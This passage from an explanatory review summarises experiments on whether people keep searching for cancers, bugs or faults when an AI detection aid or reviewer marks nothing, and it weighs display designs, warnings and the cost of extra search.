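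Developers who started from an automated review mostly commented on the places it flagged, while unaided developers commented on widely varying parts of the code. With ChatGPT's review, developers reported more minor problems than they did unaided, but the number of serious problems they reported did not rise. They kept 89% of the issues it raised, saved no time and were no more confident in the result. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites these findings as a reason not to trust automated reviews too much.

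People seem to search less in places that an AI reviewer hasn't flagged. But every automated review in the experiment flagged something, so the comments may have drawn attention away from the rest of the code rather than made people trust it more. Both kinds of automated review also put their findings into words, so the experiment doesn't show what the ability to explain adds.

No experiment has turned up that varies whether an AI reviewer can explain itself and counts the mistakes people miss in the text or code it didn't flag. The closest is *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), but judging a headline is a different task from searching a program for bugs. A straightforward experiment would show one group flagged lines of code and another group the same flags with reasons, with the same few bugs in the unflagged code for both.

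### How much a trust rating reveals about vigilance

People's behaviour often changes without a matching change in their reported trust or confidence. The nurses' gaze shifted without a significant change in their trust, and the developers changed where they commented without becoming more confident. The paper on fake news warnings describes an earlier experiment in which a more detailed "machine learning" label helped people detect false news but lowered their reported trust in the system.

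The correlation in the fact-checking study allows a rough estimate of how much a rise in trust might matter. Suppose, generously, that the whole correlation of −0.29 between trust and the use of evidence is causal. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the rise of 0.26 points was about 0.28 standard deviations, which would reduce the use of evidence by

0.29 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations

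In Gao and colleagues' code review experiment, trust was 0.58 points (about 0.83 standard deviations) higher with detailed explanations than with a bare recommendation. An increase of that size would reduce the use of evidence by about 0.24.

In the second chocolate experiment, inspectors' omission rates on AI misses had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If trust affected those omissions as strongly as it is assumed to affect the use of evidence, the omission rates would rise by about two and five points. This is only an illustration, since fact-checkers reading evidence and inspectors scanning chocolate may have little in common. But it suggests that even a clear rise in rated trust could come with a loss of vigilance too small for an experiment with 30 people to detect.

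The ratings are also ambiguous. Someone who agrees that a system is "reliable" may mean that its alarms are usually right, that it rarely misses anything, or both, and explanations mostly concern the alarms. A question about unmarked cases, like the one Moher and colleagues asked, would show whether trust had extended to those cases, but only search times and missed targets can show whether people had become less careful.

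## What keeps people searching when the system marks nothing?

The most useful experiments on keeping people vigilant count the targets people miss. Psychologists at the University of Warwick have run several in which people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms. The researchers paste pictures of real cancers onto healthy mammograms, so they know where every cancer is. These experiments test ways of presenting an aid, but none compares a system that explains its decisions with one that only gives verdicts. A method that keeps people vigilant when they use aids in general might not prevent any further loss of vigilance caused by a system's ability to explain.

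### A message only when the aid suspects something

In *The message matters*, Francesca Patterson and Melina Kunar tested an aid that gave its verdict in words beside the mammogram and marked no location. In two of their four experiments, a message appeared only when the aid flagged a possible cancer. In the other two, every mammogram had a message, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the aid found nothing. In each experiment, 36 to 39 students judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the cancers, missed the other 10 and raised 90 false alarms.

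A blank space and the words "Cancer Absent" gave people the same information, because in both cases ten of the 190 unflagged mammograms (5%) showed a cancer. Yet people missed more cancers when every mammogram had a message than when unflagged ones were left blank (*p* = 0.007), and the gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider (*p* < 0.001). The increase in misses must have been largest among the cancers that the aid had missed, because total misses rose as the gap widened. This result favours a blank over the words "Cancer Absent".

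False alarms were almost equally common with both kinds of display. The blank may have slowed people's searches, but Patterson and Kunar don't compare search times.

The researchers had expected people to search more exhaustively when no message told them that the mammogram was clear. People would then stop searching too early less often, which fits the finding that misses fell without a rise in false alarms. Another possible explanation is that people who get a verdict on every mammogram start reading the verdict instead of the image. Every group had an aid, so people who saw no message may still have missed more than they would have alone. Each version was also tested in a separate experiment with its own participants, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

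People missed the fewest cancers overall when a message appeared only for suspected cancers and read "Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely". The advantage of the definite wording may have little to do with vigilance, because when the message read "Cancer Likely" and again appeared only for suspected cancers, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result.

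The "okay" message in the chocolate experiments resembled the display that led to more misses. Removing the message would be easy, but if the system explains its decisions, people might then rely more on the absence of a box.

### Marks at once, on request or after a first search

Another approach is to let people search before they know what the aid has found. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared three ways of showing an aid's red boxes. Each session had 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which showed a cancer. The aid boxed 60 of the cancers correctly, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and showed no box for the other 20.

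In both experiments, each participant did one session in which any boxes appeared together with the mammogram. In the other session, they first judged each mammogram unaided. In Experiment 1 they could then ask to see the boxes, while in Experiment 2 they always saw the boxes and then gave a final answer. Experiment 1 had usable data from 19 participants and Experiment 2 from 20.

| Change in display | Cancers missed overall | Cancers with no box | Cancers with a misplaced box | False alarms |
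|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "at once" to "on request" | 26% → 32% | No significant change | No significant change | 30% → 17% |
| From "at once" to "after a first search" | 29% → 21% | No significant change | Fewer missed | No significant change |

People who could request the boxes did so on only 34% of mammograms, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They therefore lost much of the help that correct boxes give, which explains the extra misses. They also raised far fewer false alarms. The data from this experiment are not very good, since many answers came within a fifth of a second and Kunar discarded 14% of the trials.

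Always showing the boxes after a first search should reduce early stopping but do less to prevent reinterpretation. It could also backfire if people search less carefully the first time because they expect the aid to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment in which people covered less of an image in a first search when they knew marks would follow.

The results leave open whether the delay helps when the aid marks nothing. On the 20 cancers without a box, the difference between the displays was not significant (*p* = 0.14), and Kunar's Bayesian analysis gave only weak evidence of no difference. The improvement came from cancers with a misplaced box, while misses of correctly boxed cancers rose from 6% to 11%.

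Even the improvement with misplaced boxes may not reflect better searching. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so anyone who mistook the wrongly boxed area for a cancer got credit for finding the real one. They spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and 0.5 seconds on the second, which is too short for a thorough new search. Kunar thinks they trusted the aid to have found something they had overlooked. If so, the delay reduced misses by making people trust the boxes more, and it would not reduce misses on mammograms without a box.

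Experienced readers can benefit from seeing an aid's marks after first reading a scan on their own. In CT colonography, which uses bowel scans to look for growths called polyps, *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* reports that this raised sensitivity from 57.5% to 64.4%. Specificity fell from 91% to 89%, not a significant change. These figures combine patients whose polyps the aid marked with those whose polyps it missed, so the gain may come entirely from the marked polyps.

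An aid's silence could be more persuasive when people have asked it about a particular spot. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had non-experts look for clusters of tiny specks in artificial images. When participants clicked on a suspicious spot, they saw a coloured circle with a confidence score if the aid had flagged it, and nothing if it hadn't. In the first experiment, the typical participant clicked on about 107 unflagged spots over 100 images and reported about 1% of them. When the aid had wrongly flagged a spot, people reported it 71% of the time.

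This looks like reinterpretation, but people might have dismissed the unflagged spots even without the aid, since most were harmless. Only four of the 40 clusters had no mark available, and Du-Crow and colleagues don't report results for those four separately. Overall, people found about as many clusters with the aid (65.7%) as without it (67.3%).

### Warning people that the aid makes mistakes

If people search too little because they overestimate the aid, telling them about its mistakes should help, whether they overestimate it because of a halo effect or because they infer from its silence that nothing is there. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which reports three experiments with 40 people each. Half read about the benefits of the aid's boxes and half about their drawbacks.

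In the first experiment, participants read a mild warning that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning had no significant effect on any type of error. In the second, one group read that the boxes were often wrong, followed by "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them.

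The strong warning reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place (*p* = 0.04) and false alarms when a healthy mammogram had a box (*p* = 0.03). It had no significant effect on misses when the cancer had no box. Half of the mammograms in this experiment showed a cancer. When Kunar and Watson repeated the experiment with cancers in one mammogram in ten, the warning still reduced false alarms but had no significant effect on misses of any kind.

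The warning also did not make people search for longer. In the second experiment, those who read it spent an average of 1.6 seconds on each mammogram, compared with 1.7 in the other group. The warning seems to have changed how people responded to boxes more than how thoroughly they searched.

This result is unsurprising, because the instructions were about boxes. "Ignore the boxes" doesn't tell people what to do when there is no box. A warning about unmarked cancers would tell them that the aid leaves a fifth of cancers unmarked and that only they can find those. The experiment could also have missed a useful effect. With only 20 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for unboxed cancers extends about 0.6 standard deviations either side of the observed difference.

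Radiologists are often told, by Hall for example, to maintain full scrutiny even when the AI flags nothing. That may be good advice, but these experiments give no evidence that it helps people find more of the cancers an aid has missed. Holding people to account may not help either, since the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment overlooked, if anything, more of what the AI had missed when its verdict stayed in the patient's file.

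### Explaining a negative finding

An explaining system could also show more information when it finds nothing, such as how often it misses a target, which areas it almost marked, or what it examined and ruled out. Its screen would then differ from a verdict-only system's on absent-signal trials, which might make people feel less reassured or more so.

A stated miss rate should correct an exaggerated estimate of the system's sensitivity. It might do less against a halo, and nothing against pace carry-over. The wording could matter a great deal, because it can make the same system look poor or excellent. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and cancer in 0.4% of women, the system misses one cancer in five, but only about one unmarked woman in 1,100 has cancer. The first number might keep a reader searching, while the second could well lead them to search less.

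None of the experiments on detection aids described so far compared people who were told the aid's miss rate with people who weren't. Matsumoto and colleagues, for instance, gave all three of their radiologists the same figures. A miss rate measured at one hospital may also be wrong at another or go out of date, which is another reason for the regular local testing that Clauser recommends in the editorial Hall quotes.

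The closest test is the second experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues. Below each image, 43 people saw a score from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to contain a cluster. They also did the task without scores for comparison. Marks appeared only when people clicked, so every image started out unmarked. The top score was informative, since 28 of the 34 images that scored 10 contained a cluster.

People adjusted their searches to the score. They spent over 10% longer on images that scored above 5 and over 5% less time on those below 4. On most of the low-scoring images, they also reported fewer clusters that weren't there. On average, the scores added 1.9 seconds to searches of about 14 seconds. The share of clusters found rose from 64% to 67%, which was not a significant change.

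A display that describes an unmarked image as unlikely to contain a target can shorten the search. It is unknown whether this leads to more misses, because each score below 10 was given to at most three images with a cluster. If the scores are accurate, it makes sense to spend less time on low-scoring images and more on high-scoring ones, though this would make the rare target in a low-scoring image harder to catch.

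Showing near-threshold areas works differently, by marking some cases that would otherwise go unmarked. Suppose an aid misses 20 of 100 cancers and readers overlook eight of those. With a lower threshold, the aid misses only ten, but the absence of a mark is now more reliable, so readers search less carefully and overlook six of the ten. They still miss fewer cancers overall if they dismiss fewer than two of the ten newly marked ones. But readers may well dismiss these cancers if the new marks have low scores and are mostly false.

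Extra marks also take time to check. The system that Taib and colleagues tested already showed every area with a score of at least 10 out of 100. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the system showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, though the heavily marked cases may also have been harder to read. An older aid, described in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, drew larger marks where cancer was more likely and placed about 2.5 false marks on each case. If those marks fell at random, only about 8% of healthy cases would have had none. Readers who see marks on nearly every case have many to check, but they rarely see an unmarked case that could reassure them.

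Showing people what the system ruled out would do the most to keep them searching. Du-Crow and colleagues describe a similar approach, tested by Cunningham and colleagues (2016), in which the aid outlined both targets and harmless items and used colour to show how likely each was to be a target. Non-experts found more targets with these outlines than with ordinary marks. The task was to find clusters of dots in a particular colour, and Du-Crow and colleagues don't give separate results for targets that the aid rated as unlikely.

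If the system examines a tumour and wrongly outlines it as harmless, the reader gets a specific reason to dismiss it, which the absence of a mark would not give. This should increase reinterpretation. But the outline also draws attention to an area the reader might never have looked at, and a radiologist may see at once that the system is wrong. Displaying the areas the system did not examine or could not judge seems safer, because it gives people a reason to search those areas without giving them a reason to stop searching.

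### How much extra search is worthwhile?

All of these measures should also be judged by what they cost. With the cost of false alarms included, extra searching pays if

*r* × *g* × *M* > *t* × *w* + *q* × *F*

where *r* is the chance that an unmarked case contains a target, *g* is the chance that the extra search finds it and *M* is the cost of missing it. On the right, *t* is the extra time, *w* is the cost of that time, *q* is the chance of an additional false alarm and *F* is the cost of one. The costs below are invented.

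In a chocolate factory where one mould in a hundred is faulty, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would miss about 22 faulty moulds in every 10,000 it passes as "okay". Inspectors in the second chocolate experiment stopped searching about 0.2 seconds sooner when the system explained its decisions. By a rough estimate, that would make them overlook three more of every hundred faults the AI missed. Suppose an inspector costs €18 an hour and a broken bar that reaches a customer costs €2.

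| For 10,000 "okay" moulds | Factory, 22 faulty | Experiment, 3,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searching 0.2 seconds longer | €10 | €10 |
| Extra faults found | 0.7 | 90 |
| Value of finding them | €1.30 | €180 |

Those 0.2 seconds were well worth spending in the experiment, but they wouldn't be in the factory unless a broken bar cost about €15. On these figures, the factory shouldn't search the "okay" moulds at all, because a full search at 3.7 seconds per mould would cost €185 and find 13 faults worth about €26 in total. The factory would therefore gain if explanations led inspectors to skip some of that work.

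In Diagnostic Imaging, Jeremy Wolfe gives a prevalence of 0.4% for breast screening. At that prevalence, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, about nine of every 10,000 women whose mammograms the AI leaves unmarked have cancer. Suppose readers spend ten seconds longer on each mammogram and find five more of every hundred cancers that the AI missed. Suppose also that their time costs €120 an hour, a missed cancer costs €50,000 in worse health and later treatment, and a false recall costs €300, including the woman's anxiety.

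The extra searching takes 28 hours, which costs about €3,300, and finds 0.45 more cancers, worth about €22,000. If readers also recall one more healthy woman per thousand, the cost rises by €3,000, but the benefit is still more than three times the cost. The extra searching stops being worthwhile at about six extra false recalls per thousand, when the recalls would cost far more than the readers' time. A measure that makes radiologists more suspicious of every unmarked mammogram could therefore do more harm than good, even if it catches some cancers.

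The calculation also assumes that the extra search is useful. If readers spend the ten seconds looking again at tissue they have already dismissed, *g* may be close to zero. Screening programmes also have a limited number of readers, so time spent on unmarked mammograms may leave less time for marked ones.

It may be better to spend the extra time only where the AI is unsure. Wolfe notes that if AI took over half of the cases, the prevalence in the rest would rise to about 0.8%, assuming the removed half contained almost no cancers. Spending ten more seconds on each remaining mammogram could then find roughly twice as many cancers per hour of extra reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a similar approach, which researchers tested on a dataset of 41,469 screening exams. The AI decides alone when it is confident, and two radiologists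 read the rest. If the AI confidently clears a mammogram that shows cancer, no radiologist reads it, so radiologists' vigilance can't catch the mistake.
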